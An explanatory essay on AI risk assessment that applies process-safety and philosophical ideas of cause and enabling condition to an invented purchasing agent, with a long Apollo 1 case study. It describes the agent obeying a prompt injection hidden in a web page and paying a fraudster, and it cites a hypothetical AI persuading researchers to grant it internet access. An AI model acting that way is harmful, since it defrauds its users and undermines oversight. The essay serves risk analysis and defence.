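# Enabling conditions and direct causes in AI risk assessment

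## Affordances, failures and the harm they produce together

When someone strikes a match, the striking starts the flame. The oxygen in the room makes the flame possible but doesn't start a fire by itself. Risk assessors call the striking a direct cause and the presence of oxygen an enabling condition, and they would want to know about both before storing paper in the room.

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk assessment requires the same separation. Internet access, memory that persists between sessions, a payment account and a place to run code do no damage by themselves, but they largely determine how far the harm spreads once an AI system makes a mistake or an attacker takes control of it.

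Philosophers disagree about whether the distinction between causes and conditions is real. On one view, it depends on what the inquirer takes for granted, so oxygen counts as a cause of a fire only for someone who includes it among the variables. Skow (2019), in *Causation, Explanation, and the Metaphysics of Aspect*, holds that the difference lies in the world. In his account, an event happens only when something does something. Striking a match is something a person does, whereas the presence of oxygen is a state of the room. A risk assessor can use the distinction between events and states without settling the dispute, because on either view the fire needed both.

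### Four terms from engineering

Much of the vocabulary comes from process safety, the branch of engineering that tries to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases at chemical plants. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) keeps a glossary of process safety terms.

A direct cause is the failure, error or attack that starts a particular course of harm. Process engineers call this an "initiating event", which AIChE's *Initiating Event* defines as the smallest combination of failures or errors that can start an incident. An enabling condition is a state that is neither a failure nor a safeguard but must be present for a direct cause to lead to harm. This definition closely follows AIChE's *Enabling Condition*. In its guidance for analysts, AIChE prefers "enabling condition" to "enabling event" because these things are generally states, which is roughly how Skow draws the distinction.

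A safeguard is a measure that people design, test and maintain to stop a course of harm. AIChE's *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* defines the term more broadly, as any device, system or action that interrupts the chain of events or reduces its consequences. The narrower definition is useful because it excludes luck, such as a room happening to contain nothing flammable when the match was lit.

A multiplier raises the frequency or size of harm in proportion to what the other factors already produce. Let f be the number of direct causes in a year, p the probability that the enabling conditions hold when one of them occurs, and s the average loss when harm follows. The expected yearly loss is then f × p × s. Doubling any factor doubles the loss, and if any factor is zero, the loss is zero. AIChE expresses an enabling condition as a unitless probability so that multiplying it by the frequency of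 the initiating event still gives a frequency.

An enabling condition is therefore one sort of multiplier, but a multiplier need not be a necessary condition. Wind makes a grass fire spread further, for example, but grass will also burn on a still day. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes "risk amplifiers", such as competitive pressure and failures of coordination, which make every category of AI risk more likely and more severe. These amplifiers also include accidents, many of which would count as direct causes in the terms above. The philosopher Toby Ord's "existential risk factor" is a similar but looser concept. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* page, citing Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), defines it as anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, whether or not the increase is proportional.

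### What a system could do, and what it can do now

The most useful terms for AI systems come from *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2024), by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies and tests advanced AI systems. The paper works backwards from damage in the world to identify what an auditor should inspect. A system affects the world through its behaviours, meaning the outputs it actually produces and the circumstances in which it produces them. Those behaviours depend on the system's capabilities, its propensities and the affordances available to it. Further back in the chain are the algorithms inside the network, the learning that formed them, and the computing power and data used in that learning. Human decisions about security, deployment, training and governance shape the whole chain.

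An affordance, in this scheme, is a resource or opportunity in the system's surroundings that lets it act on the world. Internet access is the standard example. A propensity is the system's tendency to do one thing it is capable of rather than another. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate propensity with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model that usually declined to write harmful material. Users who jailbroke the model, meaning they got around its refusals, showed that it had been able to write such material.

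A system's capabilities can then be divided into three kinds. Its absolute capabilities are everything it could do under any hypothetical set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities include its contextual capabilities, plus whatever it could do with further affordances it could obtain from its current position.

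A system that could browse the web if it had an internet connection has the absolute capability to browse, but without a connection it lacks the contextual capability. In a more extreme case, a trained model in cold storage could hold a conversation if someone loaded it, but until then it can do nothing. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers unaided, but that with web access it could find a calculator page and get the sum there. Six-digit addition would then be a reachable capability but not a contextual one. Newer models no longer have this difficulty with addition, but the distinction still applies to any task that a system can do only by first fetching a tool.

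Under these definitions, affordances can grow while absolute capability stays fixed. Absolute capability already covers every hypothetical set of affordances, including the one in which the system has an internet connection. Actually connecting the system adds some behaviours to the contextual and reachable sets but none to the absolute set, just as giving a licensed driver car keys does not improve their driving. Conversely, a model's absolute capabilities may rise a great deal while it trains offline on a fixed body of text, even though all it can do in that context is predict the next piece of text.

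Two deployments of one model can have the same absolute capabilities but very different potential for harm, and a risk assessor will not be able to tell them apart by testing the model in isolation.

Affordances and absolute capabilities are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Sharkey and colleagues treat the prompts and retrieval databases around a model as parts of the AI system, so changing them can alter the system's absolute capabilities. Developers often add a tool together with instructions for using it. The tool is a new affordance, and the instructions may add a skill. Persistent memory can also affect both, since the ability to store notes is an affordance and the contents of the notes may change what the system knows how to do.

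Greater capability can also lead to more affordances. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only contact with the outside is a terminal that researchers use to talk to it. Its contextual capabilities are small. But if it can persuade the researchers to give it internet access, its reachable capabilities are large, and an inventory of its present affordances would understate the danger. Sharkey and colleagues also expect capability and affordances to become correlated at high levels because very capable systems are more attractive to thieves and better able to copy themselves elsewhere.

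*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), also from Apollo Research, keeps this definition of affordance and adds the term permission, meaning an authorisation to use an affordance. A permission may be narrower than the affordance. For example, a bank login might technically allow payments to anyone, while its owner authorises payments only to known suppliers. How much this restriction reduces the risk depends on what enforces it. If only the agent's instructions do, an attacker who persuades the agent to ignore them can use everything the login allows.

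Stix and colleagues also describe catastrophe as the product of an enabling condition and a direct cause, like the oxygen and the match. The enabling condition is a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get for itself, enough resources, affordances, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of human control. This state does no harm until there is a catalyst, which could be misalignment (the system pursuing aims its developers did not intend) or a malfunction. They concentrate on a system's surroundings partly because researchers still understand its capabilities and propensities poorly. Surroundings are easier to check, since an assessor can look up, for example, whether an agent has a payment account.

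Other writers use the same words differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, uses "affordances" for the components and design of the system and counts running code as a "capability". Even Sharkey and colleagues call affordances "more direct causes of risk" than the distinction between training and deployment, meaning that affordances are closer to the harm. An affordance is still not a direct cause in the engineering sense, because it does not start anything.

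### A purchasing agent

Suppose a firm gives an AI agent the job of buying its supplies. The agent can read the web to look up products and prices, and it can remember what it learned about suppliers in earlier sessions. It can also pay suppliers with the firm's money, and it can write and run code, which helps with long price lists. This example and all figures in it are invented.

One day the agent opens a web page in which someone has hidden an instruction to send money to a certain account. The agent obeys the text as a command when it should treat it as information, which security researchers call prompt injection. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA and the security firm Lakera, gives almost the same example, in which a plugin fetches web text containing an order to transfer funds and the agent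 carries it out.

The attack is the direct cause of the loss. Web access exposed the agent to the malicious instruction, and payment access let it send money when it followed that instruction. Without the payment account, the same attack on the same model might have produced only an odd recommendation on a buyer's screen. Memory and code execution affect how long the damage lasts and how far it spreads. If the agent has saved the fraudster's account number in a supplier's details, it may pay the fraudster again next week, after the web page is gone. If it runs a script to settle the open invoices, the wrong account number can go into the whole batch.

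Harm can also occur without an attacker. The agent might misread the price of a box on a genuine web page as the price of a single item and order far too much. The direct cause is then the agent's error, but the payment account is still an enabling condition.

Everyday explanations tend not to distinguish enabling conditions from direct causes. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for AI agents, says that a group of incidents happened "because AI agents had tools to do irreversible actions", such as sending emails, running code and modifying databases. This is true in that the tools were an enabling condition, like the air in a house fire. They explain why mistaken actions did lasting damage, but not why the agents took those actions, which anyone trying to prevent the next incident will also want to know.

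### How a list of hazards miscounts

Many risk assessments list hazards and rate them one at a time. This helps assessors avoid overlooking hazards, but it handles affordances badly and can err in opposite directions.

One error is to give the affordance no weight. The purchasing agent's payment account does no harm alone, so a list of harmful things omits it. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, shows how this can happen even in a careful scheme. It criticises earlier classifications of agent risks for mixing origins, behaviours and outcomes in one flat list that treats prompt injection and unauthorised access as the same kind of thing. Its own classification has separate dimensions for the source of a risk, the failure in the agent's behaviour and the resulting harm.

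That is an improvement, but the sources still don't include a working payment tool, because they cover tools only when something is wrong with them, such as a tampered description or falsified output. Spending money is listed under behaviours, as an example of an action taken without enough confirmation, and unauthorised transactions are listed under harms. The account itself, which the firm could decline to grant, has no entry of its own.

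The opposite error is to count the affordance repeatedly. Ghosh and colleagues list prompt injection and memory poisoning (the planting of false information in an agent's memory) as separate security failures, each with its own harm. They are fine as illustrations, but the purchasing agent's fraudulent payments could fall under prompt injection, because that is how they began, and under memory poisoning, because that is why they recurred. An assessor who added up the losses listed under each failure would count some of the money twice.

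Giving the affordance its own line in the assessment can count the same losses twice. Let A be the yearly loss from planted instructions and B the yearly loss from ordering mistakes, both with the payment account in place and with no overlap between them. The total is A + B. An assessor who thinks payment access should also be listed might add a line for it, equal to the losses that would disappear without it. If all of those losses require the account, the new line is also A + B, and the total doubles even though the agent hasn't changed.

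Lists of society-wide risks have the same difficulty. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, in which the experts saw one another's reasoning and could revise their answers. If organisations and governments add no new AI-specific protections, two risks tie for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. One is AI with dangerous capabilities and the other is competition between developers. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, at 21.5 per cent for the first and 16.6 per cent for the second.

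Dangerous capabilities and competition are not much like direct causes. Saeri and colleagues define dangerous capabilities as ones that may lead to mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or failures, and they define competition by its tendency to make the release of unsafe systems more likely. Both cause harm largely through other things, several of which are listed separately among the 24. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge part of this overlap, noting that an AI system that helped to make a biological weapon would plausibly belong both under dangerous capabilities and under weapons and cyberattacks. The ratings are useful for comparing concerns, but adding them together would count some harms more than once.

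A sounder method is to enter each affordance once and connect it to every course of harm that needs it. Engineers can do this with a fault tree, a diagram that traces one unwanted event back to the combinations of events and conditions that can lead to it. Sharkey and colleagues also recommend an audit whenever someone proposes to expand a system's affordances. In the purchasing agent's case, connecting the payment account adds no new hazard to the list, but it makes the existing ratings for planted instructions and ordering mistakes out of date.

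## Deciding whether a factor is a cause, a condition or a safeguard

Before connecting the payment account to every course of harm that depends on it, an assessor must decide whether the account is a cause, a condition or a safeguard. The assessor must also classify the planted instruction, the agent's memory and any checks the firm has set up. When a match starts a fire, the match seems obviously the cause and the oxygen in the room a condition, but philosophers have found it hard to say why. Assessors face the same difficulties when they classify the parts of an AI deployment.

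### Philosophical tests

In 1843, John Stuart Mill observed that an event usually follows from several earlier facts together, and that people call one of them the cause and the others mere conditions. He thought this distinction had no philosophical basis. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, quote his conclusion that the real cause "is the whole of these antecedents". By that standard, the cause of the purchasing agent's fraudulent payment was the hidden instruction, the web connection, the payment account and everything else the payment required. Mill's view keeps the payment account in the assessment, but it gives every factor the same label, so it doesn't help an assessor who needs to know which factors set off incidents and how often.

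The legal philosophers Hart and Honoré argued in 1959 that people choose causes more systematically than Mill supposed. As Cheng and Novick explain in *Causes versus enabling conditions* (1991), Hart and Honoré thought two contrasts guide the choice: between what is abnormal and what is normal for the thing in question, and between a free, deliberate human action and everything else. A dropped cigarette is abnormal in a way that oxygen is not, so people name the cigarette as the cause of a fire. But if the fire broke out in a laboratory where staff take special precautions to keep oxygen out, people could sensibly name the oxygen.

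In the purchasing agent's case, the attacker's hidden instruction has both marks of a cause, because it was deliberate and web pages don't normally contain such instructions. Nobody intended the ordering mistake, but misreading a price is still abnormal for an agent that usually reads prices correctly. But what counts as abnormal depends on the setting. A connected payment account is normal in a firm that lets its agents spend money, but it would look like the cause of the same loss in a firm that forbids it.

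Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, tried to state exactly how a cause relates to the other conditions. In his example, experts trace a house fire to an electrical short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It wasn't sufficient either, since the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or with an automatic sprinkler in the right spot. Mackie calls the short circuit an INUS condition, which is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the fire.

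An INUS condition is an insufficient but necessary part of a combination of factors that is unnecessary but sufficient for the outcome. The short circuit was insufficient because it could not have set the house alight by itself, and necessary because the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler would not have produced the fire without it. The combination was unnecessary because the house could have caught fire in some other way, and sufficient because nothing more was needed.

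Mackie also gives this as a formula. Let A be the short circuit, X the rest of its combination, and Y all the other combinations that would start a fire. A is an INUS condition of the fire if "AX or Y" is necessary and sufficient for the fire, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. Someone who says that A caused a particular fire usually also means that A and X were both present and that no combination without A was present, so an investigator who blames the short circuit has to rule out the oil stove.

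The formula carries over to the purchasing agent. Suppose the unwanted result is a payment that the firm should not have made, and that it can come about in only two ways:

- The agent obeys a planted instruction, and it has web access and a payment account, and no spending cap blocks the payment.
- The agent misreads a price, and it has a payment account, and no spending cap blocks the payment.

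Each combination is enough to produce a bad payment, but not if any item is missing. The payment account is in both combinations, while the planted instruction is in only one, so only the account is necessary for any bad payment. Mackie's definition allows for a factor that is necessary in this way. A fault tree shows the same structure with logic gates.

The formula does not separate causes from conditions. Web access and the planted instruction are both INUS conditions, just as the flammable material and the short circuit are. To explain why people call only some of these conditions causes, Mackie adds the idea of a "causal field", the range of cases within which someone is looking for a difference. Someone who asks "What causes influenza?" may want to know why some human beings catch it and others don't, or why only some of the people exposed to the virus fall ill. The virus can be the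 answer to the first question but not to the second, which is only about people who were exposed to it.

Mackie says it is generally arbitrary whether a feature counts as a condition or as part of the field, but that nobody can treat it as both at once. An assessor who studies only agents with payment accounts has made the account part of the field, so comparing those agents will never show that the account contributes to a loss.

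### How people separate causes from conditions

Cheng and Novick, who are psychologists, developed the idea of a field into a theory that they could test. They proposed that a factor looks like a cause when the effect is noticeably more likely with it than without it, across the set of cases that the question brings to mind. The difference is

ΔP = P(effect when the factor is present) − P(effect when the factor is absent).

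If a factor is present in every case being compared, those cases can't show how likely the effect is without it. Cheng and Novick predicted that people would then call the factor an enabling condition if it makes a difference in some other set of cases, and irrelevant if it never does. For example, someone asking what caused a forest fire compares the day of the fire with other days in the same forest. Lightning struck that day but not on most others, so they would call it the cause. Oxygen was present every day but makes a difference in other sets of cases, so they would call it an enabling condition. They would call the stones on the forest floor, which make no difference in any set of cases, irrelevant.

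In one experiment, 78 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, read two stories about plants. In the first, a farmer's five cornfields get equal sun and water, but corn ripens only where the soil is rich. In the second, dandelions grow in the sunny parts of a family's yard but not under the oak trees, although the soil and water are the same throughout. The students all knew that plants need nutrients, sunlight and water, but 90 per cent called nutrients a cause of the corn's growth and only 7 per cent called them a cause of the dandelions' growth. For sunlight, the figures were 12 per cent for the corn and 93 per cent for the dandelions. Most students called water a condition, not a cause, in both stories.

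Cheng and Novick also varied how common the decisive factor was. Some students read that four of the five fields had rich soil, and others that only one did. The difference had no discernible effect on their answers, which is evidence against the view that a cause has to be unusual. The percentages leave out students who had a different comparison in mind (between 11 and 17 per cent for each version of a story), but the pattern was the same with them included.

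The theory suits AI agents better than Mackie's formula in one respect, because it doesn't require any combination of factors to guarantee the result. An agent may obey an instruction hidden in a web page on one visit and ignore it on the next. The theory also explains why two competent people can disagree about whether the payment account is a cause or a condition. An investigator who compares the day of the fraud with ordinary days will call the hidden instruction the cause, since the account was connected on all of those days. A manager who compares two agents that run the same model and face the same attacks, but finds that only one can make payments, will call the account the cause. Both are right about their own comparison, but a risk assessment needs a label they can share.

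### The process-safety test

Guidance on layer of protection analysis from AIChE's Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) provides a test that doesn't depend on who is asking. Layer of protection analysis is a simplified method for assessing one accident scenario at a time. An analyst estimates how often the initiating event occurs, how likely each safeguard is to fail and how bad the consequences would be.

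Under the CCPS definition, a factor is an enabling condition only if nothing has gone wrong with it, no one put it there to stop the harm, and the scenario could not reach the loss without it.

Suppose a chemical plant makes several products in turn, and a loss of cooling is dangerous only while the plant is making one of them. Making that product is an enabling condition. It isn't a safeguard, and it isn't a failure either, because the plant is supposed to make it. If the cooling fails once every five years and the plant spends a quarter of its time on that product, the two coincide about once every 20 years. This estimate multiplies the frequency of cooling failures, 0.2 a year, by the probability that the plant is making that product, 0.25.

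CCPS notes that most scenarios in this kind of analysis have no enabling conditions. A condition that always holds has a probability of 1, so an analyst can leave it out without changing the result. Someone assessing an AI agent should still record it. The payment account may be connected all year, but the firm can disconnect it, and the firm can't work out the effect of doing so if the scenario omits the account.

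CCPS separates enabling conditions from "conditional modifiers", which are also probabilities but generally apply after a release of hazardous material or energy. Its guidance gives the example of a small building where instruments run on nitrogen and workers enter only a few times per shift. If a nitrogen line breaks, the chance that the leak is large enough to make the air unsafe and the chance that someone is inside are both conditional modifiers, because they affect whether the leak hurts anyone but not whether it happens.

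For the purchasing agent, the equivalent of a release is when money leaves the firm's account. Web access and the payment account enter the scenario before then. The chance that the bank fails to recover the money is a conditional modifier because it applies after the payment. Whether it belongs in the calculation depends on what the firm is measuring. Recovery makes no difference if the firm counts unauthorised payments, but leaving it out would overstate the risk if the firm counts money permanently lost.

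### Sorting the purchasing agent's affordances

The same factor can have different labels in different scenarios, so each entry in the table applies to a particular course of harm.

| Factor | Course of harm | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | Fraudulent payment | Direct cause | It is an attack, and it starts the scenario |
| Misread price | Excessive order | Direct cause | It is an error, and it starts the scenario |
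| Web access | Fraudulent payment | Enabling condition | It works as intended, and the agent can't reach the page without it |
| Payment account | Both of the above | Enabling condition | It works as intended, and the agent can't pay without it |
| Persistent memory | The same fraud again next week | Enabling condition | Without it, the false account number would disappear with the session |
| Code execution | False account number in a whole batch of payments | Enabling condition | Without it, the agent can't run the script that pays the batch |
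| Spending cap | Any payment above the cap | Safeguard | The firm sets and tests it to block such payments |

The assessor has to specify the course of harm before classifying a factor such as code execution. Code execution is an enabling condition for the batch of fraudulent payments but not for a single payment, which can go through without a script. If the assessor instead treats the single payment and the batch as one scenario with a varying loss, code execution is a multiplier that raises the average loss. Either treatment is reasonable, but using both would count the same loss twice.

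Web access is hard to classify because it can both let the attack in and widen the damage. After obeying a planted instruction, the agent might use the same connection to send the firm's supplier list to a stranger. Web access is still an enabling condition, even though the attack came through it, because the agent reads ordinary pages through the same connection every day without starting any scenario. It enables both the attack and the wider damage, but the assessor should not multiply by its probability twice. If the attack arrived over the web, the connection was working then and will probably still be working when the agent sends the list.

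The classification of an agent's memory depends on what is in it. A memory that works properly is an enabling condition, but a false account number stored there is a failure that may go unnoticed for weeks. CCPS calls such failures unrevealed or latent, and contrasts them with revealed failures, such as a feed pump that stops and quickly disturbs the whole process. The difference affects the risk calculation if, for example, the firm connects the payment account only on Fridays. A planted instruction that works only when the agent reads it will succeed on about one working day in five. A false account number saved on Tuesday will still be there on Friday, so the assessor can't divide the risk by five unless something reliably finds and corrects the entry first.

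An affordance granted by mistake also fails the test. If the firm had decided that the agent should never make payments, but an administrator connected the account anyway, the connection is a failure. This matches Hart and Honoré's laboratory example, where oxygen counts as a cause because the staff meant to exclude it. The account has the same technical powers in either firm, but here the assessor has to estimate how often such mistakes happen and how long they last.

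Analysts often get this wrong in the chemical industry too. *Use and Misuse of Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers*, a conference paper by Chastain, an engineer at Eastman Chemical Company, calls these factors some of the most contentious in layer of protection analysis. One common mistake is to use an enabling condition when a scenario needs two failures at once. For the purchasing agent, the equivalent would be a planted instruction that arrives while the spending cap is broken. Calling the broken cap an enabling condition would make it look like part of normal operation, when it is a failed safeguard that someone ought to repair.

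A cap on payment size counts as a safeguard only against harms that it can block. It stops one large payment, but a fraudster may avoid it by asking for many small ones, unless it also limits the daily total. A low account balance can limit a loss just as well on a given day, but it is not a safeguard if the firm merely happens to be short of cash, because nobody designed it to stop fraud or will keep it low for that purpose.

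### Whether the labels only reflect our interests

Someone who agrees with Mill could find this sorting convenient and still deny that it reflects any real difference between the factors. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Hitchcock and Knobe quote, declined to discuss the "principles of invidious discrimination" by which people single out one cause among many. If people call something a cause because they disapprove of it or want to change it, an assessor's labels may reflect little more than the assessor's concerns.

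There is good evidence that disapproval affects everyday judgments about causes. Hitchcock and Knobe describe an experiment about a receptionist who runs out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant each take one. Only assistants are allowed to take pens. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the statement that the professor caused the problem 5.2 on average, and the same statement about the assistant 2.8. In the story, professors and assistants both usually take pens, so a difference in frequency can't easily explain the result.

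People tend to rate a factor as more of a cause when it departs from what was supposed to happen, even if nobody is to blame for the outcome. In a study with 3,422 participants, Hitchcock and Knobe told a story in which a pharmacist and a doctor must both approve a drug. The doctor breaks hospital policy by approving it, and the patient recovers. Participants rated the doctor's decision 3.9 as a cause of the recovery and the pharmacist's 2.5. In another story, two wires cause a short circuit by touching a battery at the same time. Participants rated the wire that was supposed to stay clear of the battery 4.9 and the one that belonged there 2.7.

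Hitchcock and Knobe conclude that everyday talk of "the cause" helps people find a good place to intervene but isn't needed for prediction. Someone who knows how each event depends on the others can already work out what would happen if any of them changed. This largely answers the objection, because a risk calculation is a kind of prediction. It requires each factor's place in the scenario, and the result is the same whatever anyone thinks of the factor.

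Whether assessors call the hidden instruction a cause or a condition makes little difference to the estimate. Suppose the instruction has been on a web page for months. One assessor calls each encounter with such a page an attack and estimates f attacks a year. Another calls the page a standing condition and the agent's visit the event. If the agent makes v visits a year and a fraction q of them are to pages with planted instructions, then v × q = f, and the two assessors get the same answer. However, they can't treat both visits and attacks as yearly frequencies and multiply them, because the result would be in events per year squared rather than events per year.

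Analysts still choose which loss to study, and where to start the scenario, according to their interests. For the same theft, the firm may start with the web page and its bank with an unusual transfer. But once they have chosen both, whether the scenario can proceed without a payment account is a question of fact.

Identifying the causes of a loss isn't enough to assign blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causation in the law separates the question of which conditions were causally relevant from the grounds for limiting a person's responsibility. A scenario might show that the loss required an attacker, a model that obeyed the attacker and a manager who connected the account without a cap, but it doesn't show what the manager knew, what duty the model's developer owed the firm, or how a court should divide the loss.

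Looking for blame can also lead an assessor to the wrong remedy. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that it generally makes sense to correct whatever is abnormal, such as the professor's habit of taking pens, but they accept that this won't always find the best intervention. The purchasing agent may well be an exception, because the abnormal factor is an attacker the firm can't instruct, while the payment account is normal but under the firm's control.

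## What fire safety teaches about controlling conditions

Fire engineers often have the same problem as the firm that owns the purchasing agent. Sparks, like planted instructions, come from many places and are hard to stop, but someone can usually control how much fuel is present. Engineers have learned to measure the ingredients of a fire separately, and they have learned from accidents which kinds of control they can rely on.

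### How fire engineers divide the problem

A fire needs fuel, oxygen and heat. Engineers draw these as the sides of a triangle because removing any one of them prevents a fire. Some textbooks add the chemical chain reaction that keeps a flame burning, which turns the triangle into a tetrahedron. The triangle shows what a fire requires, but not how likely a fire is or how much it will destroy.

The fire load helps with the second of these questions. It is the total heat that everything combustible in a space would give off if it burned completely, usually divided by the floor area. If a room of area A contains masses m₁, m₂ and so on of materials that release H₁, H₂ and so on per kilogram, then

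fire load per square metre = (m₁H₁ + m₂H₂ + …) / A.

A 20-square-metre storeroom holding 400 kilograms of wood, which releases about 17 megajoules per kilogram when it burns, has a fire load of 340 megajoules per square metre. Mehaffey and Bert (1997), in *Fire Protection*, a teaching module for American engineering students, explain that once a whole room is alight, the fire's duration depends on the quantity of combustibles and how fast they burn. The longer the fire lasts, the more it weakens the building.

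The fire load is the same whatever starts the fire. Removing half the wood halves the heat available to a fire, whether a cigarette or a faulty heater starts it. Similarly, if the bank allows no overdraft, the balance in the purchasing agent's account limits what the firm can lose before someone tops up the account, whether the agent obeys a planted instruction or misreads a price.

For flammable gases and vapours, engineers also grade places by how often an explosive atmosphere is present. In the system used in Europe and many other countries, Zone 0 is a place where an explosive atmosphere is present continuously, frequently or for long periods, such as the space above the liquid in a petrol tank. In Zone 1, it is likely to occur occasionally in normal operation. In Zone 2, it is unlikely in normal operation and would last only a short time. The rules for electrical equipment are strictest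 in Zone 0. Many American plants instead use Division 1 for places where an ignitable mixture can exist in normal operation, and Division 2 for places where one should appear only if something goes wrong.

These measures roughly match the factors in the expected yearly loss, f × p × s. Controlling sparks lowers f, the number of direct causes. The zone is a rough rating of p, the probability that the enabling conditions hold when a spark occurs. The fire load limits s, the size of the loss.

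The US National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) combines these kinds of control in a diagram called the Fire Safety Concepts Tree. It starts from an objective, such as protecting the people in a building, and divides into two branches, "prevent fire ignition" and "manage fire impact". Mehaffey and Bert describe the 1995 edition, and NFPA's *Guide to the Fire Safety Concepts Tree* (2021) has the same two branches.

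Mehaffey and Bert illustrate the prevention branch with a laboratory that wants to use a small amount of organic solvent. The laboratory could control the fuel by using water instead, choosing a less flammable solvent, or working in a fume hood that carries the vapour away. It could control the heat by banning electrical equipment that might spark. Or it could keep fuel and heat apart by storing the solvent in an isolated cabinet.

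On the other branch, designers accept that a fire will start. They limit the fuel in the building, install sprinklers, build fire-resistant walls, provide escape routes and restrict how many people can be inside.

An "or" gate joins the two branches, so success on either meets the objective. If prevention fails with probability a, and the measures for managing the fire then fail with probability b, the chance of missing the objective is a × b. Designers commonly use both branches. US nuclear regulations, reproduced by CustomsMobile, require power plants to prevent fires and to quickly detect and put out those that still occur.

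Fuel affects both how likely a fire is to start and how large it gets. A less flammable solvent is harder to ignite, and a smaller bottle of it makes a smaller fire. A better guard against sparks only makes ignition less likely, and if it fails, it does nothing to limit the fire. This is a good reason to work on enabling conditions such as fuel, even when the direct cause looks easier to fix.

### The Apollo 1 fire

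On 27 January 1967, the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee died in a fire during a launch rehearsal at Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Their spacecraft stood on an unfuelled rocket. NASA later named the mission Apollo 1, although investigators called it Apollo 204. (Apollo Research, which studies AI systems, is a separate and much later organisation.)

The crew were in a sealed cabin full of pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch (psi), a little above the pressure outside. Air at sea level is about 21 per cent oxygen, which accounts for roughly 3.1 of its 14.7 psi, so the cabin held more than five times as much oxygen as the same volume of air. It also contained a lot of nylon, including strips of Velcro and netting to catch dropped objects, and the flames spread along both.

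NASA's *Investigation and Analyses*, part of the review board's report, reconstructs the fire almost second by second. Instruments recorded an electrical disturbance about ten seconds before the crew reported a fire. The pressure burst the cabin about 15 seconds after the crew's report, and the atmosphere inside was lethal about 11 seconds later. The inner hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut. Even under routine conditions, the crew needed at least 90 seconds to open it.

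Investigators took more than 1,000 items out of the cabin and examined individual wires under magnification, but they never identified what started the fire. They thought the most likely cause was an electric arc near the floor on the left side of the cabin. Tests showed that sparks from an arc could ignite material several inches away in high-pressure oxygen. Circuit breakers act too slowly to prevent this, so the board concluded that nobody could eliminate arcs as a source of ignition.

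According to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968), the only explanation the committee heard for treating the Apollo 204 rehearsal as safe was that NASA officials believed they had removed every source of ignition. Since a fire needs fuel, oxygen and an ignition source, they thought this was enough. Their logic was sound, but they were wrong about the ignition sources and had no other safeguard.

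Officials also had a record of success to reassure them, but it was weak evidence of safety. NASA's *Report of the Apollo 204 Review Board* notes that the same spacecraft had already spent 6 hours and 15 minutes in pure oxygen above normal atmospheric pressure, about two and a half times as long as on the day of the fire. If fires start at a constant rate of λ an hour, the chance of seeing none in 6.25 hours is e^(−6.25λ). Even at a rate of 0.48, or about one fire every two hours, that chance is 5 per cent. NASA had a longer record with earlier spacecraft, but Apollo was considerably more complex.

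The danger from the oxygen was already known. American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, a copy of a NASA history, quotes a 1964 article by Frank Hendel, a scientist at the company that built the spacecraft. Hendel warned that pure oxygen was a fire hazard even at 5 psi, and especially on the launch pad. So before the accident, people could have known a great deal about the conditions for a fire while knowing very little about which wire might start one.

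The board couldn't name the initiator, but it listed six conditions that led to the disaster:

- a sealed cabin, pressurised with oxygen
- combustible materials throughout the cabin
- vulnerable wiring that carried the spacecraft's power
- vulnerable plumbing that carried a combustible and corrosive coolant
- inadequate means for the crew to escape
- inadequate provision for rescue or medical help

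Only some of these are enabling conditions in the process-safety sense. The oxygen and the combustible materials mostly fit, since the oxygen was there by design and most of the materials were serving their intended purpose. The wiring and plumbing were weak points where a failure could start or feed a fire. The last two items are missing safeguards. A single list was enough for the board because it wanted every item fixed, but an assessor estimating the chance of another fire would have to distinguish between them.

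After the fire, NASA changed several of these things at once. NASA's *Safety* describes the redesigned spacecraft, in which fibreglass products replaced the nylon Velcro and metal replaced many plastic parts. Covers protected the wiring, and the crew had a fire extinguisher, emergency oxygen masks and a new one-piece hatch that they could open in less than seven seconds. In *NASA Response to Findings, Determinations, and Recommendations* (1968), the Senate committee judged the strict control of combustible material the most significant improvement.

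Controlling the fuel was still not enough. TIME's *Change in the Atmosphere* reported that in one series of tests after the fireproofing work, 13 of 28 deliberately started fires burned fiercely in oxygen at launch-pad pressure. NASA then decided to fill the cabin on the pad with 60 per cent oxygen and 40 per cent nitrogen, at about 16 psi. That mixture contains about three times as much oxygen as ordinary air, but NASA (2018) says tests showed that it greatly reduced the fire hazard.

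NASA still used pure oxygen in orbit, at the much lower pressure of 5 psi. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, a copy of another NASA history, gives the reasons. A mixed atmosphere at sea-level pressure would have required a complete rebuild, because the spacecraft could not hold that pressure in space. The control system might also have let in too much nitrogen, which the crew could not detect and which could have killed them in their sleep. Switching between the cabin's mixed gas and the pure oxygen in their suits could have given them the bends. NASA therefore reduced the oxygen on the pad, where the crew could do without pure oxygen, and relied more on other measures in orbit.

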